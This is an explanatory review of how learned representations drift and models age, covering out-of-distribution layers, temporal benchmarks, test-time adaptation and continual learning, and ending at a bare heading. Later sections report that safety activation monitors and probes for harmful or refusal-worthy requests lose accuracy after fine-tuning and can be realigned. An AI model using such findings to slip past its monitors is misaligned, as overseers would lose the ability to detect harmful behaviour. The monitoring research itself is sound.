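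The tunnel effect, in which a network's later layers lose accuracy on new datasets, depends heavily on the training data. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained 64 networks and fitted 8,604 linear heads to compare accuracy at the last layer with accuracy at the best layer. In 39 networks the last layer retained less than 80% of the best layer's accuracy on new datasets, and in four it retained at least 95%. The effect was weaker with more training classes, higher image resolution, and random cropping and flipping, which raised the average share of accuracy retained from 64% to 78%. Among widely used networks trained on the full ImageNet, only ResNet-50 showed the effect. Kirichenko and colleagues and Rosenfeld and colleagues used ResNet-50 for most of their image experiments, so refitting on an earlier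 layer might have recovered more accuracy.

Both tunnel studies tested features on new classes, which is harder than recognising old classes under new conditions. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, kept the classes the same. With plenty of labelled data from the shifted distribution, the best earlier layer beat the last one by 1.6 to 16.8 percentage points in convolutional networks. In vision transformers, the difference ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 1.3. Results were similar with more flexible heads, so the last layer's deficit is probably not only due to information being in a form that a linear head can't use.

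On Waterbirds, however, the last layer had lost almost none of the information needed for the task. Heads fitted on shifted data reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.9% from the last layer and 94.0% from the layer before it. Heads fitted only on the original training data made poorer use of that information, reaching 79.4% from the last layer and 86.7% from the one before. Uselis and Oh used some shifted data to choose settings, so an operator with no new labels might not do as well.

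### The same test on newer image encoders

Recent encoders learn from far more data, but the loss of accuracy is still split similarly between the head and the features. *Stranger Things* (2026) tested DINOv3, an encoder trained without labels on about 1.7 billion images, on objects that appear without their usual neighbours. With an ordinary linear head, accuracy was 23.9 points lower on these scenes than on typical ones. Fitting the head on images with objects pasted into new surroundings reduced the gap to 6.0 points, so about three quarters of it came from the head. The paper attributes the rest to the frozen features, but pasted images only imitate real unusual scenes, so a head fitted on real ones might reduce the gap further. More pretraining data didn't shrink the gap with an ordinary head, which was 19.3 points for the first DINO model and 21.5 for the second.

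Better features can make results worse if the part of the system that uses them stays fixed. *Align or Fail* (2026) substituted DINOv3 features into a system that outlines and names every object in an image. Performance improved on images like the training data but dropped sharply on street and railway scenes. DINOv2 features caused no such drop on street scenes. The paper traces the failure to a mismatch between the DINOv3 features and the fixed recognition stage.

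*Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) reports that the final layers of vision transformers perform worse as inputs shift further from the training data. However, the paper had no direct measure of the shift and inferred its size from how much retraining the encoder helped. Retraining helps most where the frozen features are poor, so this estimate of the shift is not independent of how well the final layers perform.

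### Language models within one conversation

A frozen language model's inputs change with every message, because the input is the whole conversation so far. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether a direction in the features keeps its meaning as the conversation grows. They used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and wrote yes/no questions with known answers. They presented each question with both answers, recorded the features at the answer, and fitted a linear probe to distinguish factual answers from false ones. If $\phi(q,a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, their measure is

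$$\text{margin} = \sum_{q} \big[\phi(q, a_{\text{factual}}) - \phi(q, a_{\text{false}})\big]$$

A negative margin means that, on balance, the probe scores false answers as more factual than true ones.

A probe fitted on isolated questions could track which answer the model is expected to give rather than which answer is true. When the researchers tested this by telling the model that it was "opposite day" and adding two examples of reversed answers, the margin became negative. For the main experiments, they therefore fitted the probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, which gave a direction that separated true from false answers in both.

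Even this direction did not hold up in longer conversations. In one script, a model comes to claim consciousness, and in another it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. For general science questions, the margin stayed roughly the same. For questions on the topic of the conversation, it reversed. The model's own answers changed as well:

| Questions | Accuracy with no prior conversation | Accuracy after the conversation |
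|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% after either script |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

Other models had written these scripts, but a live conversation with Gemma about consciousness had a similar effect. When the script was an argument between two models, the margin switched back and forth as the speaker changed. Two science fiction stories, one about a language model that gains consciousness and one about a civilisation inside the sun, caused much smaller changes. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the features follow the role the model is playing, and that its underlying knowledge has not changed. Much of the reversal was undone by adding a final exchange in which the model criticised its earlier claims about chakras.

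The inputs cause this drift, since the weights never change. A single message can partly reverse it, so it is not gradual decay. It also does not show that information has been lost, because the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that the features still identify the whole conversation in exact arithmetic. Flipping the probe's sign would not repair the probe, because it would then give wrong results on general questions. A repaired probe would have to use a different direction or take the topic into account.

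The drift also affects attempts to control a model. The researchers fitted a similar direction just before the answer and pushed the features along it. This made the model more likely to say yes with no prior conversation and after the consciousness conversation, but more likely to say no after the chakra conversation.

The study covers only a few conversations and concepts, and it does not show that the directions at the answer cause the model's behaviour. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter one, perhaps because the smaller model is worse at following a long context. Qwen3 14B, from another model family, also showed the reversal on opposite day, but its answers to the harder questions were too unreliable to test the rest.

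Probes can remain useful under other shifts. *Legible Failures* (2026) fitted probes to detect when language models confuse which facts in a prompt belong to which entity, then tested them without refitting on prompts with new names, new filler text or a different amount of distracting material. In all six models, the probes still detected errors better than the model's own confidence did. These shifts changed the prompt's content but did not give the model a new role to play.

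## How fast do fixed models age on real data?

Researchers built or picked most of the shifts described so far, such as birds on the wrong background or sketches in place of photographs. Landers's ageing gas sensors were an exception. To measure how fast a model ages in use, researchers freeze it and test it on data from later years. Holzinger and Colletti (2026) did this in *Drift Happens* for about 20 networks on each of three datasets.

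### The temporal drift matrix

They divide each dataset into periods. For every period $i$, they train a model on all the data up to and including $i$, freeze it, and test it on every period $j$, earlier and later. The results fill a temporal drift matrix:

$$M_{ij} = \text{performance on period } j \text{ after training through period } i$$

Each row follows one model through time. The diagonal, where $j = i$, shows how a model does on the last period it trained on, using examples held out of training. The cells with $j > i$ show how it does on the future. Holzinger and Colletti summarise the matrix by its decay:

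$$\text{decay} = \operatorname{mean}_{i}\, M_{ii} - \operatorname{mean}_{j>i}\, M_{ij}$$

For measures of error they reverse the sign, so a positive decay always means that later results are worse.

The overall decay can be positive even if no model ages. Suppose there are three periods, and the models trained through the first, second and third are right 60%, 80% and 90% of the time on every period, because later models have more training data. The diagonal averages 77%. The future cells hold two results from the first model and one from the second, so they average 67%, and the decay is 10 points. Models with early cutoffs are tested on more future periods, so they count for more in the future average. In the largest of the three matrices, which has 104 periods, the first half of the models account for about three quarters of the future cells. Single rows therefore measure ageing more reliably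 than the overall decay does.

### Portraits, reviews and papers

The dataset covering the longest period contains 37,921 yearbook portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, and the task is to tell male from female. Holzinger and Colletti trained twelve networks from scratch and fitted linear heads on nine frozen encoders that other developers had pretrained. The table shows some of the results. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so the last column shows the decay as a share of the model's initial margin above 50%.

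| Model | Accuracy at the cutoff | Accuracy on later years | Decay | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, medium | 92.3% | 78.4% | 13.9 | 33% |
| Convolutional network, large | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 | 32% |
| ConvNeXt-S, frozen | 79.8% | 70.6% | 9.2 | 31% |
| ViT-S16, frozen | 72.2% | 61.8% | 10.4 | 47% |
| DINOv3-S, frozen | 65.8% | 57.9% | 7.9 | 50% |
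| Smallest plain network, no built-in image structure | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 | 37% |

(The paper's text gives 62.3% as the plain network's starting accuracy, but its results table lists that figure as the accuracy on later years.)

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the networks best suited to images learn sharp cues, such as hairstyles, that belong to one period and are the first to fail. Frozen encoders would then be steadier because their features are coarser. The decay column makes the evidence for this look stronger than it is. The convolutional networks lost a smaller share of their above-chance accuracy than the plain network did, and they remained more accurate on later years than any frozen encoder. In three of the four families trained from scratch, the smallest networks also decayed less than the larger ones, so the effect of a network's design is hard to separate from that of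 its size. Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge this, and note that they averaged over a few random seeds (five for the portraits, three for the text tasks) without significance tests.

The results also vary with the training cutoff. For models trained through 1944, the order reverses: frozen encoders lost 21.4 points on average and convolutional networks 16.7. Models trained through 1978 were more accurate on later years than on 1978 itself, by 5.3 points for the convolutional networks and 4.4 points for the frozen encoders. Small portraits from the late 1970s were evidently hard to classify by sex, perhaps because so many boys had long hair.

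Every model's accuracy falls to nearly 50% at the widest gaps between training and testing, about what the constant guess described by Kang and colleagues would score on balanced classes. But a gap of 100 years is possible only for models trained through 1913 or earlier, and these were trained on few portraits. The large residual network (a convolutional network with shortcuts between layers) trained through 1944 still averaged 82.9% over the following seven decades.

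The other two tasks use text. In one, models predict the star rating of an Amazon review from its wording, using 300,000 reviews from 2014 to 2023 grouped into half-year periods. Squared error is computed for each star rating and then averaged, so that the many five-star reviews do not dominate. The frozen encoder DeBERTa-v3 decayed the least of all 19 models, with its error rising from 0.806 to 0.849. Recurrent networks, which read a review word by word, had some of the largest increases, between 0.106 and 0.128, but their error on later reviews was still lower than DeBERTa-v3's, at 0.80 to 0.82.

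In the other text task, models use the title and abstract to assign scientific papers from 2000 to 2025 to seven subject categories. The measure is ROC-AUC, averaged over the categories. DeBERTa-v3 lost 6.5 points, the second-largest loss among 20 models. ELECTRA, another frozen encoder, lost 7.3, and all the others lost between 2.5 and 3.7. An encoder that ages slowly on one task can therefore age quickly on another.

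### Do the features still carry the information?

When the encoder is frozen, every row uses the same encoder, and each diagonal cell uses a head fitted on data through that period. The diagonal therefore measures how well the old features work when only the head is refitted. If the diagonal stays high, a linear head can still get the information from those features.

| Task and measure | Model | Early cutoff | Middle cutoff | Late cutoff |
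|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits, accuracy (1944, 1978, 2012) | ConvNeXt-S, frozen | 96.3% | 80.6% | 73.7% |
| | CLIP, frozen | 94.3% | 69.9% | 74.7% |
| | DINOv3-S, frozen | 82.7% | 60.3% | 71.1% |
| | Large convolutional network, trained from scratch | 97.1% | 85.9% | 93.2% |
| Reviews, error (2017, 2020, 2023) | DeBERTa-v3, frozen | 0.758 | 0.753 | 0.776 |
| | RoBERTa, frozen | 0.792 | 0.800 | 0.812 |
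| | BERT, frozen | 0.929 | 0.876 | 0.911 |
| Papers, ROC-AUC (2008, 2016, 2024) | DeBERTa-v3, frozen | 93.4% | 93.6% | 92.1% |
| | BERT, frozen | 97.4% | 97.6% | 95.1% |
| | ModernBERT, frozen | 98.0% | 98.2% | 95.6% |

On both text tasks, the diagonal is nearly flat. These figures are also lower limits on what the encoders retain. In 2020, a linear head on RoBERTa's summary vector had an error of 0.800, but a recurrent network that read RoBERTa's vectors for each token had an error of 0.614.

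The drop along the diagonal on the portraits does not necessarily mean that the features lost information. The convolutional network trained from scratch also did worse in 1978, so part of the drop that year comes from the portraits themselves. By 2012 that network had recovered and ConvNeXt-S had not, but results for single years are noisy. The same ConvNeXt-S head that scored 73.7% on 2012 scored 91.2% on 2013. The heads also had to fit every portrait since 1905, and a single linear rule may not suit a century of changing fashions even if the features contain everything it needs. A head fitted only on recent portraits might do much better, but Holzinger and Colletti did not fit one.

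A more serious problem is that the encoders' pretraining data probably included material from the later years used for testing. Developers pretrained all of the encoders within roughly the last decade, largely on material from the internet. In the CLIP model "trained through 1944", only the head was limited to data from that period, while the encoder was pretrained on many photographs from later decades. Holzinger and Colletti themselves attribute the mild decay on scientific papers to an encoder that had already learned the vocabulary. A high diagonal for 2008 or 2016 is therefore weak evidence that features stay useful beyond the period of their training data.

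The late cutoffs are a fairer test, because BERT and RoBERTa both came out by 2019 and cannot have been trained on reviews from 2023 or papers from 2024. From 2020 to 2023, BERT's errors on reviews rose by only 4% and RoBERTa's by 1.5%. On papers, BERT's score fell by 2.5 points between 2016 and 2024. But the score of ModernBERT, released at the end of 2024 and presumably trained on much newer text, fell by 2.6 points. If BERT's old features were the cause, ModernBERT's score should have fallen less, so the papers probably became harder to classify. This comparison covers only a few encoders on two easy tasks, but it gives no sign that features become less useful within about five years.

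### How common is ageing?

*Drift Happens* follows the design of an older benchmark. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, trained networks on the earlier years of several datasets and tested them on the later ones. With ordinary training, the results were:

| Task | Training period | Later period | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex from yearbook portraits | 98.0% | 79.5% | 18.5 |
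| Land use from satellite images | 58.1% | 54.1% | 4.0 |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 73.0% | 61.3% | 11.7 |
| Death in hospital (ROC-AUC) | 90.9% | 72.9% | 18.0 |
| News category from headlines | 79.4% | 70.4% | 9.0 |
| Subject of scientific papers from titles, 172 categories | 53.8% | 45.9% | 7.8 |

Yao and colleagues report an average drop of 20% in their abstract, but these drops average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the original scores. They tried other training methods, including several meant to produce features that hold across periods, but none was consistently better than ordinary training. Some of the decay is concept shift. For example, the phrase "neural network attack" was once typical of computer security papers but later became more common in machine learning.

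Wild-Time cannot show how often models age, because Yao and colleagues admitted only datasets on which performance fell substantially. They left out a rainfall dataset for lack of a clear gap. A model trained on the earlier months was right 46.1% of the time on the later ones, and a model trained on both periods was right 47.6% of the time. (This comparison is a useful control, since a model that has trained on the later period shows how hard that period is.)

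Another widely repeated figure is that 91% of machine-learning models degrade over time. It comes from Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They combined four standard kinds of model with 32 datasets, which gave 128 pairs, and reported degradation in 91% of the pairs. For each pair they ran 20,000 simulated deployments. Each one trained a model on a year of data up to a random date $t_0$ and tested it after a random delay $\Delta$, giving the relative error

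$$E_{\text{rel}}(\Delta) = \frac{\text{MSE}(t_0 + \Delta)}{\text{MSE}(t_0)}$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. A value of 2 means that the error has doubled since training.

The 91% is a share of these pairs, not of deployed models. Fifteen of the datasets record flight delays at US airports and eleven record stock prices, so these two subjects make up 104 of the 128 pairs. The other six datasets cover waiting times at a hospital and the weather in Basel. Vela and colleagues state no threshold for how much worse a model must get to count as degraded. The degradation patterns they list include errors that become more variable while the median stays low, and errors that rise and fall with the seasons.

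The figure is even weaker evidence about neural features. Three of the four kinds of model were linear regression, random forests and boosted decision trees, which have no learned representation in the sense used here. The fourth was a small neural network, and nobody examined its internal activations or refitted its last layer. Some models of patient traffic and weather had virtually the same error for several years. On one weather dataset, a linear model stayed accurate while the neural network's error rose sharply after a good first year, although both had the same training and test data. Vela and colleagues warn against assuming that data drift will inevitably break a model.

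### Models trained on the web

Models trained on web data age at different rates depending on the subject. Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023), in *TiC-CLIP*, collected 12.7 billion captioned images dated from 2014 to 2022. They tested OpenAI's CLIP models, which were trained on data up to 2020 to match images with captions. The CLIP models were about 8% less accurate than similar models with newer training data at matching images and captions from 2021 and 2022, and the gap was wider for captions that mentioned COVID-19. The gap was about 1% for recognising ImageNet's object categories, but about 4% for motor vehicles. The training sets also differed in other ways, so age may not explain all of the difference.

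On photographs from Flickr, the old and new models held up equally well. Garg and colleagues also measured how far each year's Flickr photographs lay from the earliest ones in CLIP's feature space, and this distance kept growing. The features therefore moved without the old models losing accuracy relative to the new ones. However, the dated Flickr photographs run only from 2008 to 2014, before either group of models finished training, so this did not test how models age after their training cutoff.

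For language models, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, used 114 snapshots of the web from May 2013 to July 2024. One of their baselines was a series of seven models with 3 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on everything up to its own cutoff, roughly two years apart. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. To allow for some months being harder than others, they subtracted the result of the July 2024 model on the same text:

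$$R_{ij} = \log \text{perplexity of model } i \text{ on month } j \;-\; \log \text{perplexity of the July 2024 model on month } j$$

A value of 0.163 means that the older model's perplexity is about 18% higher.

| Test text | $R$ on text from around the cutoff | $R$ on later text |
|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 0.037 | 0.163 |
| News sites | 0.020 | 0.107 |
| Wikipedia pages | 0.017 | 0.066 |
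| Stack Overflow (programming questions) | 0.056 | 0.146 |
| Documentation of PyTorch, a software library from 2016 | 0.057 | 0.196 |
| Documentation of NumPy, a software library from 1995 | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| Mathematics questions and answers | −0.028 | −0.022 |

The models aged quickly on PyTorch, which was new and changing fast, and hardly at all on NumPy. On mathematics, they did slightly better than the July 2024 model, even on text from after their cutoffs. Li and colleagues found that web snapshots from before February 2016 were the most useful for this subject. The July 2024 model had also trained on more text than the earlier models, which may explain part of their disadvantage on other subjects.

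Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, removed that difference. They trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on each year of web text, always with the same number of tokens, and repeated this for three collections of web pages. With $L(s,t)$ for the loss on text from year $t$ after training on year $s$, the excess loss is

$$\Delta L(s,t) = L(s,t) - L(t,t)$$

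Comparing each model with one trained on the test year itself keeps differences in the year's difficulty or the amount of training data from being mistaken for decay. The excess loss relative to that baseline grew smoothly with the gap between the training and test years, and it was larger when models were tested on later years than on earlier ones. This is the cleanest evidence that language models age, but it concerns whole models and doesn't show how much of the loss refitting the output layer would recover.

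Some of this drift comes from changes in how the data are gathered rather than in the world, and these changes can make a model appear to age. Thomas and colleagues found that several measures of the text changed most sharply in 2017, when Common Crawl, the organisation that collects the pages, began to cover many more sites.

A fixed model can also score higher on more recent material. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on material sorted by date. Both versions did worse on more recent papers when matching citations to scientific papers, but better on more recent articles when answering questions about news from 2007 to 2020. GPT-5.6 came out in 2026, so at least the news articles were probably not new to it. These trends may reflect how hard each year's material is or how much the web contains about it, so a falling score alone doesn't show that a model has aged.

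Whether a model's score is rising or falling, it usually changes slowly enough to forecast. Across 19 open models and 12 dated datasets, Thomas and colleagues found that the latest year's score predicted the next year's better than any other single year's score did. Using it instead of the average of all past years cut the typical prediction error by about a third.

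## Does updating a deployed model stop the drift or add to it?

An operator can counter ageing by retraining the model on recent labelled data. But changing the encoder's weights also changes its features, and any component that uses those features must then work with the new ones. The features can change even when the task, the data and the model's performance stay the same.

### Drift with nothing new to learn

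Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, derived the speed of this movement for a simple linear network. Its encoder multiplies the input $x$ by a matrix $U$ to give the features $z = Ux$, and its head multiplies $z$ by a matrix $W$. The network learns to reproduce $x$, and a penalty of strength $\gamma$ keeps the weights small. Training continues indefinitely, one random example at a time, and the distribution of examples never changes.

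Only the product $WU$ affects the output. For any rotation $Q$,

$$(WQ)(Q^{-1}U)\,x = WUx$$

so replacing $W$ with $WQ$ and $U$ with $Q^{-1}U$ rotates the features but leaves the output alone. The penalty stays the same too, because a rotation doesn't change the size of the weights. The best solutions therefore form a continuous set with equal loss, and training noise moves the weights along it:

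1. At any of the best solutions, the gradient averaged over all inputs is zero, but the gradient for a single example usually isn't. Each update pushes the weights slightly off the set.
2. The loss is higher off the set, so later updates pull the weights back. The deviations stay bounded, with a variance proportional to the learning rate $\eta$.
3. While the weights are off the set, single-example updates also move them a little along it. Nothing reverses this movement, because the loss is the same everywhere on the set, so the weights wander in a random walk.

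If the inputs have $n$ independent Gaussian components with variance 1, the features of a given input rotate at the rate

$$D = \frac{\eta^3\gamma^4\,(n-1)(n+2)}{16\,(1-\gamma)}$$

where $D$ is half the average squared angle, in radians, per update. Squaring the size of an update gives two of the three factors of $\eta$, and the variance of the deviations gives the third. With $n = 3$ and $\eta = \gamma = 0.1$, the features typically turn by about 21 degrees in a million updates. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the same turn takes a billion. In this network, then, gradient noise is a slow source of drift, and a low learning rate nearly stops it.

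A network's representation of a frequent input drifts more slowly than its representations of other inputs. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov added one input that appears with probability $\alpha$ among random ones. When $\alpha$ is one half, their formula for high-dimensional inputs and a weak penalty gives the frequent input 46% of the drift rate of the others. By the same formula, both drift faster than they would if no input were frequent, 3.7 times as fast for the frequent input and 8 times as fast for the others.

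Without the penalty, this network would not drift at all, because it could reproduce every example exactly and single-example gradients would vanish. A network too small to reproduce everything has no such escape. Pashakhanloo, in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (2025), studied networks that learn to ignore part of their input. One of them compresses $n$ inputs into $p$ features and rebuilds the inputs from those. The relevant directions have variance 1, the ignored ones have a much smaller variance $\lambda$, and the features of relevant inputs drift at the rate

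$$D \approx \frac{\eta^3\lambda^2\,(p-1)(n-p)}{32}$$

Doubling the variance of the ignored part therefore makes the features drift four times as fast. If this carries over to larger networks, a bird-sound encoder that keeps learning beside a busy road might drift faster than one in a quiet forest, even after it has learned to ignore traffic. Most networks in the study are small and linear, but a simulated nonlinear one also showed the effect.

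### Learning new tasks while keeping old ones

Real updates usually teach a model something new, which is another cause of weight change. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) trained ResNet-18, an image network with 18 layers, on 20 tasks in sequence, each with five new ImageNet categories. After every task, they gave the network the same held-out images from the first task and compared its features with earlier ones. They tried four training rules.

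| Rule | What it protects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | Nothing | Learned each new task but quickly lost earlier ones |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Weights that mattered for earlier tasks | Old images kept nearly the same features, but the network learned later tasks poorly |
| Learning without forgetting | The previous model's outputs, measured on the new images | Kept old tasks better than plain training did, with moderate drift |
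| Replay | Accuracy on 300 stored images per category, mixed into training | Kept old tasks best, with steady drift |

Under replay, the features of first-task images moved further with each new task, and fastest in the later layers, while accuracy on that task stayed high. Images from the same category still formed recognisable clusters, but the clusters changed place and shape. The network's own head could adjust to these changes because it trained with the encoder on the stored images, but a classifier outside the training loop would not be updated.

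Si and Qin found the same pattern in a recurrent network with 256 units that learned 18 simulated cognitive tasks, such as indicating the direction of a stimulus after a delay. With replay, accuracy on earlier tasks almost always stayed at 95% or more, but activity over a whole trial of the first task correlated at 0.59 between the first checkpoint and the last. Each unit's average activity was more stable (about 0.63) than the timing of its activity (about 0.43).

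To test how suppressing drift affects learning, Si and Qin added a penalty to replay for moving the features of first-task images from their original values. A stronger penalty reduced drift and preserved first-task accuracy, but the network learned new tasks less well. This does not prove that drift itself helps learning, because the penalty also rules out weight changes that may be useful for other reasons. Si and Qin acknowledge that a different way of anchoring the features might suppress drift with less harm to new learning. They also used only one order of tasks, and told the network at test time which task each image belonged to.

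A theoretical analysis suggests where such an anchor might go. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Drift and Dependence*, derived an upper bound on the generalisation gap of replay, which is the difference between a model's expected loss on all $T$ tasks and its loss on the examples it trained on. For any layer $l$,

$$|\text{gap}| \;\le\; (T-1)\sqrt{2\sigma^2 K_l} \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{N}\,C_l}$$

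Here $\sigma$ reflects how widely the loss can vary. $K_l$ measures how far the features of stored examples differ from the features of all data from the same old tasks. This difference can arise even if the operator stored examples at random, because the encoder trained on those examples and may overfit them. Gong and colleagues call the difference drift, although it compares two sets of features at one time rather than tracking a change over time. $C_l$ measures how strongly the training examples depend on one another and how much information the layers above $l$ contain about them. $N$ is an effective sample size that cannot exceed the number of stored examples per old task divided by the number of old tasks. With 1,500 stored examples for each of 19 old tasks, $N$ is at most 79, however much new data arrives.

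This is an upper bound, so it doesn't show that replay must fail. A second version of the bound favours stabilising a middle layer, because the stored examples represent the old data less well in later layers, while the many layers above an early layer can amplify any mismatch there. Gong and colleagues report that holding a middle layer steady worked better than holding an early or late one. Si and Qin anchored the last two of their network's four stages, so an earlier anchor might have interfered less with new learning.

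### Models that adapt to unlabelled data

Replay needs labels for the new data, and these often arrive late or not at all. Test-time adaptation avoids this problem by updating a deployed model using only its live inputs. The best-known method, Tent, applies to networks with batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations by their mean and spread over a batch of inputs, then apply a learned scale and shift. For each new batch, Tent recomputes the means and spreads, then takes a gradient step on the scales and shifts to lower the entropy of the model's predictions.

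Lowering the entropy of a model's predictions makes the model more confident. This helps if its most likely answers are mostly right, but it also reinforces the wrong ones, and their effects accumulate. A model that assigns every image to the same class with complete certainty has zero entropy, so it satisfies the objective perfectly.

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, tested how long adaptation methods keep working. They built streams of 7.5 million ImageNet photographs with two kinds of artificial damage, such as blur and noise, one fading in as the other faded out. They adjusted the severity to keep a frozen 50-layer network's accuracy roughly constant throughout, at one of three levels. They call a model collapsed if it does worse than the frozen one.

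| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Recompute means and spreads only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA: also restores 0.1% of the weights at each step | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA: ignores uncertain or repetitive predictions | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA: ETA with a penalty for leaving the original weights | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
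| RDumb: ETA with a full reset every 1,000 steps | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Short tests can miss collapse. On an older benchmark a tenth as long, ETA reached 43.8% and showed no sign of it. Recomputing the means and spreads is safe over any length of time because each batch starts afresh, so errors don't accumulate. EATA avoided collapse in this network, but with a vision transformer it scored 38.5% on the medium stream, below the frozen model's 42.0%. RDumb only resets the model to its original weights at regular intervals, yet it matched or beat the earlier methods on every benchmark.

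More recent methods have not solved the problem. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, ran several of them on the same streams. On the hard stream, a frozen vision transformer scored 14.8%, but the same network scored 11.0% with REM (2025) and 1.8% with CMF (2024).

Fixed resets also erase useful adjustments along with the errors. When Lim and colleagues repeated a cycle of four kinds of damage 20 times, a recent method called ROID improved from 35.3% on the first pass to 38.0% on the last. With fixed resets, it stayed at about 35.7%.

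Their own method resets only when necessary. It averages the model's raw scores over a batch and measures how concentrated the resulting prediction is on a few classes. If the concentration rises above its running average, it resets the layers nearest the output, and more of them if the rise is large. Adding this method to ROID raised accuracy in the repeated cycle from 35.7% to 43.0%. On the hard stream, ROID scored 12.5% alone, 15.4% with fixed resets and 22.2% with selective ones.

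These streams are a narrow test because the damage is artificial and the correct label of each photograph never changes. They don't show how adaptation would handle new fashions in portraits or new vocabulary in papers. A method that never sees a label is also still subject to the impossibility theorems of Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, under which two situations with identical inputs can require opposite answers.

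### Classifiers and indexes left behind

An update can improve a model and still break the classifiers, probes and search indexes that depend on its old features. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* reports that stored safety classifiers fell to chance-level performance under artificial perturbations. This is weak evidence of how often real updates cause such failures, because real updates may behave differently, as the paper notes in its appendix.

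Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested real updates to two open language models, Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion). Duan trained linear probes to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data and requests that the model should refuse, then kept the probes fixed while the model changed. Some updates compressed the model to use fewer bits. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weight matrices, or with QLoRA, which does the same on a compressed model. The 2,520 tests covered six layers and five versions of each probe.

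| Update | Median change in ROC-AUC | Tests with a drop of 0.05 or more | Tests ending below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the method | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The typical damage was much smaller than in the artificial experiment, but in about one in seven tests after fine-tuning, Duan considers the resulting probe unusable. Probes for personal data were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for refusal probes. The refusal probes usually kept working even though some of the updates retrained the model's refusals, so changing a behaviour doesn't necessarily break the probe for it.

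ROC-AUC also understates the practical harm. The harmful-request probes lost a median of only 0.024 in ROC-AUC, but at a threshold that falsely flags 1% of harmless requests, the share of harmful requests they caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

The updated models still contained most of the information. Duan fitted new probes to them in 42 cases, and the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance.

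### Translating new features into old ones

Fitting a new probe takes labelled examples. Duan also tried a repair that needs none, which is to run the old and new models on the same inputs and find the matrix $A$ that best maps the new features back to the old ones:

$$\min_A \sum_i \lVert A\,z_{\text{new}}(x_i) - z_{\text{old}}(x_i)\rVert^2$$

The old probe then reads $A\,z_{\text{new}}$. In 216 tests, 111 probes needed repair, and this method repaired all of them. Duan's criterion was lenient, since a probe counted as repaired if it regained half its loss or rose above 0.70. But the most fragile probes, those for personal data, returned to 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted to wrongly paired activations made the probes much worse, so the repair depends on a real correspondence between old and new features.

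Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found faster decay in small language models that were still training, where stored probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. Applying a matrix and a constant shift, again fitted without labels, restored the probes in all nine cases. A rotation alone recovered only about half of what they had lost, so the features had also stretched or sheared. The random rotation in Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's linear network is therefore only part of what happens in these language models.

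Updates can destroy information too. Dingeto also trained models to make their activations resemble reconstructions of those activations from text. Even newly fitted probes then lost accuracy, and realignment cannot recover information that the features no longer contain. The models still predicted text as well as before, so measuring only this main task would have missed the loss.

One way to prevent such losses is to train small heads alongside the model to predict the content that people will later probe for. Dingeto did this for 64 chosen words in a language model with 160 million parameters. New probes could then detect the words with a ROC-AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 in ordinary models, and the model's own loss did not measurably rise. The benefit faded within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning without the heads, and it never extended to other words.

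Search systems face the same problem on a larger scale. They store a vector for every document and return the documents whose vectors are nearest the query's. When the encoder changes, new query vectors no longer match the stored ones, even though the documents are the same. *Drift-Adapter* (2025) fits a map from new vectors to old ones on a sample of documents and applies it to each query. According to *When the Bill Falls* (2026), *Drift-Adapter* reports finding 95% to 99% as many of the ten best matches as a fully re-encoded index would. *When the Bill Falls* argues that reusing an old index only postpones re-encoding. The stored vectors still come from the old encoder, so the search can't use anything in the documents that only the new encoder can detect.

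Re-encoding does not always require rebuilding the whole index. Many indexes link each vector to its neighbours so that a search can move quickly towards the best match. *Standardized Tolerance for Adaptive Reuse and Repair* (2026) describes a method that keeps some of these links for the new vectors, because documents that were close under the old encoder often remain close under the new one. Keeping every link can make the search miss many good matches, and the number missed depends on the pair of encoders.

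### Frozen features or current ones

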